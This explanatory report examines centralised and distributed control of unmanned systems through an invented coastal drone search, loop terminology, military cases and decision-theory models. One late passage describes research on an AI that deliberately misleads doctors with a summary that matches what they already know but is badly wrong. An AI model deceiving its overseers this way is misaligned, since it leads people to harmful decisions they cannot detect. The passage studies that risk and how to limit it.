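# Centralised and distributed decision-making in autonomous platforms, and the loss of central control

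## The parts of an unmanned system and who decides in it

An unmanned system is a vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard, together with the people, equipment and communications that direct it. The vehicle may be an aerial drone, a robot boat or a driverless car. Some vehicles do only what a remote pilot tells them from moment to moment. Others receive a task and work out the steps themselves, and a group of them can divide a task among themselves by exchanging messages, without a person taking part.

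As more of this work moves into the machines, it becomes harder to tell who is deciding, and where. Under centralised control, one decision-maker gathers information from all the vehicles and tells each one what to do. Under distributed control, the vehicles decide for themselves, using their own sensors and messages from one another. Many designs mix the two. Speed is the most obvious of several practical reasons for moving decisions out to the vehicles. However, the person responsible for the mission has reason to worry about this, because they may see less, foresee less and be unable to call the machines back.

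### Platform, station, link and people

The platform is the vehicle itself, which carries the sensors and equipment. Someone directs it from the control station, which includes people and computers, and the link is the communication channel between the two. SKYbrary's *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, lists the same three parts and adds that the station is usually on the ground or on a ship but may be on another aircraft. The U.S. Code (2023) also counts the links and the controlling components as part of the system, and it defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated without the possibility of direct human intervention from on board. Every correction therefore has to come over the link or from the platform's own software.

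The two main human roles are the operator, who directs or supervises one or more platforms, and the commander, who sets the purpose and limits of the mission and is accountable for it. One person may do both jobs, and the terms vary by industry. In *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the "operator" is the person or organisation running the flights, the "remote pilot" is the person at the controls, and the "remote pilot-in-command" is responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. At sea, the closest equivalent to a commander is the ship's master. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will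 regulate ships* (2026). The code is voluntary for now, but IMO expects a binding version to enter into force in 2032.

An unmanned system can also have more than one control station. ICAO calls the transfer of piloting control from one station to another "handover", and each extra control position makes it more likely that people will lose track of who has control. A fatal example comes from a crewed warship. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, describes the collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* in the Singapore Strait in August 2017. The ship was in a backup steering mode that let other consoles on board take over the steering unilaterally. Control passed inadvertently from the helm to a second console, the lee helm. The crew became confused, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but the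 National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely.

### An invented search along a coast

The rest of this report uses an invented case as its running example. A small boat is missing, and eight drones are searching the coast for it. One operator works in the single control station on the shore, and one commander decides which stretch to search and when to give up. Each drone flies at 20 metres a second and carries a camera that produces 4 megabits of data a second (Mbit/s). All eight drones share a single 10 Mbit/s link, and a message takes 0.6 seconds to travel one way.

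These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Even so, the station cannot receive all the video live, because the eight cameras together produce 32 Mbit/s, more than three times what the link can carry. A drone also travels 12 metres while a message is on its way.

### One decision from sensing to acting

Suppose the camera on drone 5 picks up a pale shape between the waves. Four steps follow. The new ship code, included in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing it. In plainer words, the steps are sensing, judging, choosing and acting.

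The camera records the shape (sensing). A person or software estimates whether it is a hull, a breaking wave or a rock (judging). A person or software then decides whether the drone should continue along its lane, circle, or drop lower for a better picture (choosing). The motors respond (acting). The camera records a new picture from the drone's new position, and the cycle starts again.

Soldiers call a version of this the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised. Roboticists tend to shorten it to sense, think, act. DiNapoli cites the legal scholars William Marra and Sonia McNeil, who say that a machine goes through such a loop hundreds or thousands of times in a single mission. Most of these cycles involve adjustments such as trimming for a gust of wind, and no operator could approve them all.

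The four steps need not happen in the same place. Drone 5 could send raw video and leave the judging and choosing to the operator. It could judge the shape on board, send a small labelled picture and let the operator choose. Or it could do everything itself and report afterwards. The ship code allows all of these arrangements, since an "agent" may be a human or software. IMO calls processes or equipment "autonomous" if, under specified conditions, they determine control actions without human intervention. Autonomy is therefore a property of a function, and it is usually a mistake to ask whether a whole ship is autonomous. For example, a ship might steer itself and still need people on board to handle the anchor.

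In the second arrangement, where the drone judges and the operator chooses, the software limits the operator's choice by determining which shapes the operator hears about. If it classifies the hull as a wave, the operator never gets to decide what to do about it. Human staffs have the same problem. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a targeting specialist who limits the commander's options by putting one target forward and disregarding others. Having the final choice gives a person much less control if they don't know what was discarded earlier.

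### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for the human's role is their position relative to "the loop", meaning the cycle just described. A human is in the loop if the machine waits for their approval before acting, and on the loop if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can step in. A human is out of the loop if the machine acts without oversight. For example, the operator is in the loop for drone 5's descent if the drone waits for approval, and on the loop if it descends unless the operator cancels.

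The most cited definitions concern weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robots by whether they select targets and deliver force only on a human command, under an operator who can override them, or with no human input. Finer scales of automation exist, but these three categories are the ones used in speeches and hearings.

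The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the modern drone. DiNapoli finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. That division was good enough for a machine with one loop, but a modern platform runs many, some inside others, so the label depends on which loop the speaker means.

Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to hit it. The same missile has a human in the loop if the loop is defined to include the decision to attack, but not if it covers only the steering.

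A driver using adaptive cruise control is also hard to classify. As DiNapoli observes, the driver is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of keeping a distance from the car ahead. The drone wingmen that the US Air Force is developing are harder still, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft is supposed to "call plays" for them and leave the execution to their software. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in the book *The Centaur's Dilemma*, holds that no such machine runs without someone in the loop, since a person wrote its code and decided to deploy it. Both usages are defensible, so the same system can be classed as having a human in the loop or out of it.

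A second weakness is that the labels record whether a person is present but not what that person can do. The US Army's C-RAM guns shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies each target, but has so little time that a former operator, whom DiNapoli quotes, described the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon to track and destroy. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. That seems to me the right way to repair the definition, though it concedes that human control depends mainly on the time and information the operator has, and that the label adds very little.

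American policy promises to keep a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons, as Providence points out, although Pentagon speakers often tell audiences that there will always be one. The governing directive asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered that directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The vocabulary needs that review, because even "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

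The ship code has run into a similar objection. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes an apparent contradiction in the code, which covers functions that run without human intervention yet requires human oversight and control. Naming the specific decision removes much of the contradiction. Software can choose the rudder angle while a person ashore follows the voyage and can take over. No definition settles the harder question of whether that person would notice a bad rudder order in time. For the coast search, someone can check whether the operator approves every descent, but "there is a human in the loop" is too vague to check.

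### Command and control

Military writers pair the words "command" and "control" so often that they abbreviate them to C2. The two words mean different things, although official definitions don't separate them well. In the broadly recognised versions given by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, command is the authority of an individual to direct, coordinate and control military forces, and control is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, including responsibility for carrying out orders. Roughly, command covers what the force should do and control covers how it does it.

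The Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann found definitions of this kind circular and set out their own in a 2002 article, *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk. Control in this sense includes a thermostat's feedback, but also standing procedures, rules of engagement and the chain of command itself. Commanding means creating, starting and stopping these structures, and changing them when the situation demands it. Controlling means monitoring them, carrying out procedures and adjusting according to plan.

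Firing a rifle involves both command and control. Deciding when to pull the trigger is command, and watching where the shots land and correcting the aim is control. If a second person tells the shooter when to start and stop, that person commands and the shooter controls. The distinction depends little on rank. An officer who passes an order down unchanged is only controlling. A soldier cut off from the group can still command, even with nobody there to take orders.

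In the coast search, the commander who moves the search area south because the wind has shifted is commanding. The operator who checks that the drones keep to their lanes is controlling, and so is each autopilot. If the operator spots an oil slick and, against the plan, sends two drones to follow it, the operator is commanding in a small way without holding the commander's post.

Pigeau and McCann argue that a drone that followed the slick on its own would not be commanding, because only humans think flexibly enough to command and only humans accept responsibility. The first reason has become less convincing. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), an Australian defence study, already described autonomous systems as able to generate novel solutions that their designers had not foreseen. The second reason remains more convincing,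 because a machine with authority to act still cannot accept responsibility for the result. Pigeau and McCann warn that the human commander may then keep the responsibility but have less authority.

### Near the event or at the centre

Drone 5 has the newest picture of the pale shape. It can drop lower without waiting for anyone, even with the link down. Pilling counts fast reaction and the ability to keep working without communications among the military attractions of autonomous systems.

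But drone 5's sensors cover only its own strip of water. It may not have received word that drone 2 has just found a lifejacket three kilometres to the north, or that the boat's owner has phoned the commander to say the hull is dark blue. The station can combine these facts and keep two drones from checking the same shape. Central control also keeps one person in charge, who can stop the search or explain afterwards why it went as it did. However, it causes delay, crowds the link and puts a heavy load on one operator's attention.

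Armed forces had to decide how much to delegate to human subordinates long before they had drones, and they have never settled on one answer. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that armies often leave more decisions to lower levels, while air forces may keep more at the centre, partly because they have a limited number of aircraft to allocate. Indian doctrine combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. The balance also depends on the mission, the information available and the political sensitivity of the operation.

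Better communications can centralise decisions as well as distribute them. Pigeau and McCann cite the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Vietnam, in which a company commander fights on the ground while the battalion, brigade and division commanders watch from helicopters, each higher than the last. Helicopters and radios had made it easy for senior officers to manage a firefight from above. A drone's communications link can have the same effect, because the channel that lets the drone report and carry on also lets a commander take over.

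The eight drones could also decide among themselves which of them checks the pale shape, instead of leaving the choice to one drone or the station. They could follow a leader, vote or hold a kind of auction. The operator might then find drone 3 circling the spot even though no single machine or person picked it for the job.

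## Handing decisions down and spreading them out

Delegation moves a decision down from a commander or operator to a machine, while distribution spreads a decision across several deciders, none of which decides for all. If the eight drones work out among themselves that drone 3 should circle the pale shape, the decision is both delegated and distributed. Swarms usually involve both, so people tend to discuss the two as a single change, but either can happen without the other.

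The table shows four ways of settling one question in the coast search: which drone covers which lane.

| | People decide | Machines decide |
|---|---|---|
| **One decider for all eight drones** | The operator assigns every lane | A planning program at the control station assigns every lane |
| **Several deciders** | Eight pilots, one per drone, agree on the lanes by radio | The drones agree on the lanes by exchanging messages |

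Delegation increases from left to right, and distribution increases from top to bottom. The planning program reduces the operator's work but leaves the search as centralised as before. If it produces a bad plan, all eight drones follow it. With eight pilots, no machine gains authority, but nobody decides for the whole group.

Strike drones in Ukraine show how much can be delegated to a single aircraft. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports the ministry's description of a drone that identifies a launcher or radar, designates it as the target and steers its own dive. Its software also compares shapes, surfaces and engine heat to tell real equipment from decoys. Russia's Tyuvik drone leaves more to people. Its developers, cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not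 Here Yet*, say that operators choose the target and the drone then completes the strike by itself. Neither design needs a second drone to share the decision. Both accounts come from the weapons' own side, so they are better evidence of what has been delegated than of how well it works.

The cells classify decisions, so a whole system rarely fits in just one. The drones in a light show fly themselves, but a central script sets where each one must be at every moment. A robotaxi drives itself but may ask a remote centre to confirm its reading of a confusing scene. A swarm may choose its own order of attack on a target that a person has set. The choice of order then belongs in the bottom right cell and the choice of target in the top left.

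Distribution makes human approval difficult mainly when it is combined with delegation, or when there are too few people for the number of machines. Confusing distribution with delegation can lead to conclusions that are too broad. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) conclude that keeping a human in the loop becomes "virtually impossible" under decentralised control. That is plausible when the machines in a swarm negotiate with each other faster than one operator can follow, but it doesn't apply to eight pilots with a drone each, who are all in the loop.

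### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched small explosive drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article on the law of drone swarms, each of the roughly 100 drones reportedly had its own pilot. The article describes the operation, which outwardly resembled a swarm attack, as a feat of coordination rather than machine autonomy.

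The evidence for this comes mostly from Ukrainian officials. President Zelenskyy said that evening that the operation had used 117 drones and "the corresponding number of drone operators" (Tyshchenko, *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia*, 2025). Three weeks later, the head of the SBU, Vasyl Maliuk, told journalists that operators had arrived at a control point at five in the morning on the day of the operation and given up their phones (Interfax-Ukraine, *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'*, 2025). He said each was given a particular aircraft to hit, along with a model of the terrain and the route.

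CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that the pilots received video and sent commands over Russian mobile phone networks. Such connections are slow and uneven, so an open-source autopilot kept each drone level and on its heading between commands. CSIS thinks image recognition probably helped with the final aim, since the SBU had studied the weak points of similar aircraft in Ukrainian museums, but it finds no public confirmation that any drone completed a strike autonomously.

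Maliuk's account also shows that much of the decision-making stayed at the centre. The pilots did not choose which aircraft to attack, and he says that he personally made the fuel tanks a priority. The Security Service of Ukraine's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence* adds that only a few people knew the detailed plan and that the president was in constant contact. Decisions about flying the drones were therefore spread across many people, but the more important decisions, about what to target, were highly centralised.

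### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers have long had scales for delegation. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
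| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

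Suppose drone 5 could get a better picture by descending. At level 5 it waits for the operator's approval, and at level 6 it descends after, say, ten seconds unless the operator objects. The difference between these neighbouring levels matters when the operator is busy or the link is down, because a drone that gets no reply stays up at level 5 but descends at level 6.

Above level 6, the scale starts to measure how much the computer tells the person about what it does. The computer acts by itself at levels 7, 8 and 9 alike. A single number therefore combines the power to act with the duty to report, although a designer could set these separately. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

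Rating automation with a single number also treats a task as one piece. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided tasks into four functions, which match the steps of sensing, judging, choosing and acting. Each function can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. Drone 5 might record video and label shapes without help, wait for approval before descending, and then fly the descent automatically. Its automation would be low for choosing and high for the other three functions.

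This profile is more useful than one overall score because it shows where the operator's choice depends on what software has already filtered out. The 2000 paper also warns that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. The coast operator no longer has to watch eight videos, but must now compare eight streams of labels and work out which describe the same object.

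The scheme has critics, including the researcher David Kaber, who questioned how much it helps designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simpler or more elaborate versions of the scheme could address some of those concerns.

Some newer designs also split the third function, choosing. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering and operations in which learned models propose actions and a rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits. A tested model of the physics then confirms or rejects the action, and a human can override the result. On drone 5, a learned model might propose a descent to 15 metres and a fixed rule might refuse anything below 30. The ten-level scale would record only that "the computer" decided, although the powers to propose and to refuse belonged to separate programs.

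A larger omission is that both schemes describe one person and one computer, so they don't cover which computer decides when there are eight. Suppose every drone may descend at level 7, acting first and reporting afterwards. The station's software might send drone 3 down, or drone 3 might claim the job by messaging the others. All eight might also descend on the same shape because none has heard from the rest. The level is 7 in each case, but in the last one the search loses seven lanes of coverage even though every drone has followed its settings.

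The levels also don't cover the rule that combines several machines' readings into one action. The drones could report a hull if any one of them detects it, or only if five agree. With the same cameras and level of automation, a faint hull that only drone 5 can make out would be reported under the first rule but not the second. The Lieber Institute article points out that engineers and commanders choose such rules long before the swarm flies. Part of the decision about the pale shape may therefore have been made months earlier, by someone who didn't know about the missing boat.

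### Decision rights, interaction and information

*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) describes command arrangements in human organisations along three dimensions: who holds the decision rights (the authority to make particular choices), who interacts with whom, and how widely information spreads. An arrangement can be open on one dimension and closed on another. In Spider's Web, each pilot had the right to fly one drone, but information was tightly restricted. According to Maliuk, even the people who built the drones and the launch containers didn't know what they were for.

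Alberts and Hayes are concerned with the arrangement that operates in practice, which may differ from the official one. For example, the coast operator may have the formal right to approve every descent. But if automated requests arrive so quickly that the operator approves them all unread, the software decides in practice, even though the organisation chart would still show a human making the decision.

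They also argue that an organisation usually occupies one or more regions of this three-dimensional space, not a single point. Its intelligence staff may work differently from its supply staff, and an arrangement that suits a crisis may be wrong once a war starts. In their view, more centralised decision-making suits situations that change slowly but hinders an organisation when conditions change quickly.

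The NATO Research Group on C2 Agility later tested these ideas in six simulations from five countries, with scenarios that included counter-piracy patrols and the stabilisation of a failing state. The group's *C2 Agility Theory* (2017) compares five arrangements, ranging from organisations that act separately to a highly networked form it calls "edge", and scores each by the share of circumstances in which it succeeded. In the Canadian simulation, organisations that did little more than avoid interfering with each other succeeded in 27 of 54 circumstances, a score of 0.50. The more networked arrangements scored higher overall, but less networked ones were more appropriate in some circumstances.

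Arrangements that kept the three dimensions in balance reached 82% of maximum effectiveness on average, against 36% for unbalanced ones. This suggests that giving subordinates more authority without the contacts and information to use it can do more harm than good. It is harder to say which dimension matters most. The group fitted this formula, in which D stands for the spread of decision rights, P for patterns of interaction and I for the distribution of information:

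agility score = 0.030 + 0.460D − 0.269P + 0.274I

The minus sign is not reliable evidence that more interaction makes an organisation less adaptable. Taken on its own, interaction rose with the agility score, as did the other two dimensions. Because all three tended to rise together across the five arrangements, the formula can't reliably separate their effects. The simulations also represented organisations and military units, so they are only indirect evidence about a group of drones. Still, the warning about balance applies to the coast search. Eight drones allowed to divide the lanes, but receiving no messages from one another, would probably do worse than eight following the operator's plan.

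### From steadying a drone to ending the search

A mission involves very different kinds of decisions. The table orders them roughly from the fastest to the most serious and shows one reasonable place to make each in the coast search. The times are only illustrative.

| Decision | Example in the coast search | Time available | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Correcting for a gust | Hundredths of a second | Each drone's autopilot |
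| Avoidance | Missing a mast or another drone | A second or two | Each drone |
| Route | Flying around a rain shower and rejoining the lane | Up to a minute | Each drone, within its assigned area |
| Division of tasks | Choosing which drone checks the pale shape | About a minute | The drones together, or the station |
| Choice of target | Treating the shape as the missing boat and sending a lifeboat | Minutes | The operator |
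| Purpose | Setting what to look for and when to give up | Hours | The commander |

The decisions at the two ends of the table are fairly easy to assign. The drones have to correct for gusts themselves, because a message to the station and back takes 1.2 seconds, which is far too long. The commander has to weigh the survivors' chances against the risk to the lifeboat crew, because the drones have no basis for doing so and the commander answers for the result. Most disagreements concern the middle rows, such as who chooses which drone checks the shape. The station would have the wider picture, but the drones could keep choosing if the station dropped out.

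The order is only a rough guide, because some fast decisions also have serious consequences. The crew of the Army's C-RAM guns has seconds to certify a target, and nobody can take back a shot. In the coast search, a drone that swerves to miss a gull might enter the path of a rescue helicopter. If the platform made every decision that the operator is too slow to make, it would therefore make some of the most dangerous ones. A person can keep some control over such a decision by setting limits in advance, for example by closing a block of airspace to the drones while the helicopter is nearby.

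The usual labels for whole systems hide these choices. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour centralised control for missions where failure would be severe. They describe hybrid control as central coordination of mission-level decisions with local autonomy for low-level behaviour. But their remedies for the weaknesses of central control include local autonomy within broad commands and rules for delegating authority. A "centralised" swarm with those remedies could divide its decisions much as a "hybrid" one does. They rate human involvement as high in centralised designs and low in hybrids, but those ratings would then depend on which decisions each design had moved.

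Each decision should therefore be classified separately, both as centralised or distributed and as made by a person or a machine. These classifications can change during a flight. If drone 5 loses its link, it might immediately take over its own route, while the commander on shore keeps the right to call off the search but for the moment cannot pass that order to drone 5.

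## Where the information sits

Moving a decision to a drone usually moves information there too. A drone that classifies shapes itself does not need to send all its video ashore, and sending less video is often the reason for giving it the task. The operator then works from the drone's summaries, which do not show what the software left out.

### Eight cameras and one link

The eight cameras produce 32 Mbit/s of video, but the link carries only 10 Mbit/s. It could carry full video from two drones, with 2 Mbit/s left for everything else. If all eight drones shared the link equally, each could send 1.25 Mbit/s, less than a third of what its camera records. Compressing the video that heavily could easily blur a small hull among waves.

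Short contact reports fit easily within the link's capacity. A text message with a time, a position, a label and a confidence score might take 2,000 bits. If every drone sent one each second, they would use 0.016 Mbit/s in total, or 0.16% of the link. Adding a small 0.4 Mbit image to each report would raise the total to about 3.2 Mbit/s, under a third of capacity.

The rest of the video stays on the drones. In an hour the cameras record 14.4 gigabytes, but the link could carry at most 4.5. Sending the remainder after the drones stop filming would take another two hours and twelve minutes.

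Suppose the software reports only shapes that it scores as at least 60% likely to be a hull. At ten past nine, drone 5 passes over a dark shape and scores it at 30%, so it sends nothing. At half past nine, the boat's owner phones to say that the hull is dark blue. The operator now wants to see every dark shape, but has no record of this one, because the drone sends nothing whether it rejects a shape or sees only empty sea. If drone 5 has kept its recording, the software can search it again using the new description. Otherwise a drone has to fly the lane again.

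The operator can partly check the software by having each drone send one picture a minute of a shape that scored just below the threshold. This would use little bandwidth, about 0.05 Mbit/s across all eight drones. The operator might eventually notice that the software keeps rejecting dark objects, but a sample this small would probably not include the missing boat.

### Local knowledge and a shared goal

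Economists faced a similar problem when they debated central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no planning authority could gather all the knowledge it needed, because much of it concerns passing local circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty cargo steamer. Statistics lose this detail by lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that planners had to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

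However, Hayek also thought that the man on the spot needs information from elsewhere to fit his decisions into the wider pattern. In a market, prices provide it. When tin becomes scarce, its users see the price rise and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, the coast station could broadcast a single number for each lane, the value of another minute of searching there. If the wind shifted, the numbers for the southern lanes would go up, and the drones could respond without wind data.

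Hayek's argument about local knowledge applies only partly to drones. He believed that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", but a drone's video is already a stream of numbers, and a link with enough capacity could carry all of it. For machines, the obstacles to sending information to the centre are mostly capacity and time, so a better radio can strengthen the case for making decisions there.

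Team theory studies decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information (Radner, 2018). Eight drones with the same software fit this definition reasonably well. The economist Jacob Marschak founded the theory and developed it with Radner. His *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) presents the team as a particularly simple form of organisation to study first.

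The designer of a team chooses everyone's decision rules in advance to get the best result on average. The main constraint is what Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, calls "informational feasibility", which means a decision can't depend on information the decision-maker doesn't have. In Arrow's example, each manager divides a resource between a joint product and a separate use, knowing only their own supply. The example can be adapted to two drones.

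Suppose drones 3 and 5 can film the same water from two angles, which is worth 1 point a minute, or search separately, which is worth 0.3 points a minute each. Each has between 0 and 60 minutes of spare flying time, with every value equally likely, and neither has the other's figure. Minutes that one drone sets aside and the other can't match are worth nothing. Arrow proves that the best rule in such a case is for each drone to set aside all its spare time up to the same fixed limit.

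Here the limit is 24 minutes. Each drone has a 60% chance of having more time than that, so the chance that both do is 36%. Raising the limit by a minute would therefore add an average of 0.36 points from joint filming but lose 0.36 points from separate searching, so a higher limit would bring no net gain. Under this rule, the drones score about 4.2 points more than if they searched separately throughout. If they first told each other how much spare time they had, they would score 8 points more than by searching separately. The exchange therefore adds about 3.8 points, and a designer should include it if communicating takes away fewer points than that.

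According to Arrow, choosing what members should report is an important but difficult problem. Engineers look for "sufficient statistics", summaries that compress measurements without making the decisions any worse. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. In the experiment reported in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, only 10% of subjects recommended the optimal arrangement. Some shared too little information and others too much, and the extra information sometimes lowered expected profit.

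Even an ideal summary suits only a particular question. A report of every pale hull is useless once the owner phones to say the hull is dark.

### Report or delegate

Team theory assumes a shared goal, but a subordinate's goal may differ slightly from the superior's. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studies a superior who knows less than the subordinate and must either ask for a report or hand over the decision. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control. Dessein finds that the superior should delegate as long as the difference between their goals is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

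A simple model adapts this choice to machines. Suppose drone 5 has to drop a marker buoy somewhere along a one-kilometre stretch of water. The right place, measured in kilometres from one end, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The drone has surveyed the water with its cameras, but the commander has seen none of it.

If the commander decides, the drone first sends a truthful report of R bits. That is enough to name one of 2^R equal sections, each 1/2^R wide, and the commander does best to aim for the middle of the one reported. When a value is equally likely to be anywhere in a section, its average squared distance from the middle is the width squared divided by 12. This gives:

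commander's mean squared error = 1/(12 × 2^(2R))

If the drone decides, it uses everything it has recorded, but its aim differs from the commander's purpose by a distance b, so the squared error is b². For example, its software might mark the middle of some floating debris when the commander would want the buoy 50 metres downwind, where survivors are more likely to be. Delegation is better when b² is the smaller of the two errors, which is when b is below 1/(3.46 × 2^R).

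| Bits in the report | Sections the report can name | Delegation wins if b is below | On the one-kilometre stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.289 | 289 m |
| 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 144 m |
| 2 | 4 | 0.072 | 72 m |
| 3 | 8 | 0.036 | 36 m |
| 8 | 256 | 0.001 | 1 m |

The distances in the last column are also the commander's typical error, meaning the square root of the mean squared error. A drone that is off by 50 metres does better than a commander with a two-bit report and worse than one with a three-bit report.

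Eight bits are a tiny message, so a narrow link is a poor reason to delegate a decision that depends on one well-chosen number. It is a better reason when nobody can say in advance which number matters. R measures only what the commander learns from the report about the right action, which may be very little. If a 0.4 Mbit photograph of foam still left the operator with a quarter of a kilometre of uncertainty, as it might, R would be about two bits.

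Reports also go out of date. Let T be the time in seconds between the drone's observation and the action, and let D measure how quickly the right place wanders in ways that nobody can predict. The commander's error becomes:

commander's mean squared error = 1/(12 × 2^(2R)) + D × T

A steady drift doesn't count towards D, because the commander can allow for it. Suppose the wandering makes the right place uncertain by 5 metres after one second and 50 metres after 100 seconds, which gives a D of 0.000025. With a three-bit report, the 1.2 seconds that the report and the order spend on the link add less than half a metre to the typical error. Waiting for a busy operator matters much more. After about 48 seconds the commander's typical error reaches 50 metres, and from then on the drone does better. After 100 seconds even a perfectly detailed report would leave an error of 50 metres.

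A more detailed report can also be older when it arrives, because it takes longer to send. If the link fell to 10,000 bits a second, the small picture would take 40 seconds to send and the text message a fifth of a second.

### Truthful machines and strategic subordinates

In Dessein's case, a better link would not solve the problem, because the subordinate has a reason to mislead. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, analyse the same kind of choice, assuming that the right action is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and that losses grow with the square of the error. The superior knows that a subordinate who wants the buoy 50 metres further along will be tempted to exaggerate, so only vague reports are believable. If the range is 1,000 metres, this bias, b, is 0.05, and their formula shows that the subordinate can credibly name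 only three zones, which are 133, 333 and 533 metres wide. The superior's typical error is then 126 metres, compared with 50 metres from handing over the decision. Once b reaches 0.25, the subordinate can credibly reveal nothing.

In this version of the problem, delegation beats asking for a report whenever b is below 0.289, however good the link is. With a truthful machine, each extra bit the link carries halves that threshold. The economic case for delegating to people therefore carries over only partly to machines. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that even with people, the result can reverse if the superior can limit the precision of the subordinate's information.

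Vetoes also affect human subordinates and drones differently. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict of interest with the subordinate is extreme. A subordinate who expects a veto has a reason to shape proposals around it, but a drone following a fixed rule does not, so the main drawback of a veto over its choice is delay.

How far an operator can trust a machine's reports depends on how its software was made. A hand-written program sends whatever its rules produce. Learned software may have acquired biases in training, such as scoring shapes too high because its developers rewarded it for finding contacts. This bias isn't strategic, but it still distorts the reports the operator receives.

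Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that might mislead on purpose. Suppose doctors know that a treatment works for 40% of patients, and they give the AI a patient attribute that happens to separate those 40% perfectly from the rest. An honest AI would identify the right patients. A hostile one could report that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and for nobody in the smaller one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with what the doctors already know, and they treat the larger group, where nobody benefits. A summary can therefore be consistent with everything known at the centre and still be badly wrong.

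Their remedy is to restrict the information given to the AI, so that it can influence only a small share of the cases. This limits the damage a hostile AI could do, but also the good an honest one could do.

### Information at the centre and an unknown bias

The buoy model is unfair to the commander in one respect, because it assumes the drone has all the useful information. Suppose the owner has told the commander which way the crew planned to row, and suppose this typically moves the right place by 60 metres in one direction or the other. A drone without this information would typically be off by 60 metres even if its b were zero, while the commander, with a three-bit report, would be off by 36 metres.

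Sending the fact to the drone would fix this and take only a few bits, but someone has to realise that the drone needs it. Otherwise, delegating to a better-informed machine can give a worse result than delegating to a less informed one. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that this can happen when the superior also has private information. The superior doesn't lose from the machine's extra information if they are free to keep the decision and can tell when to do so.

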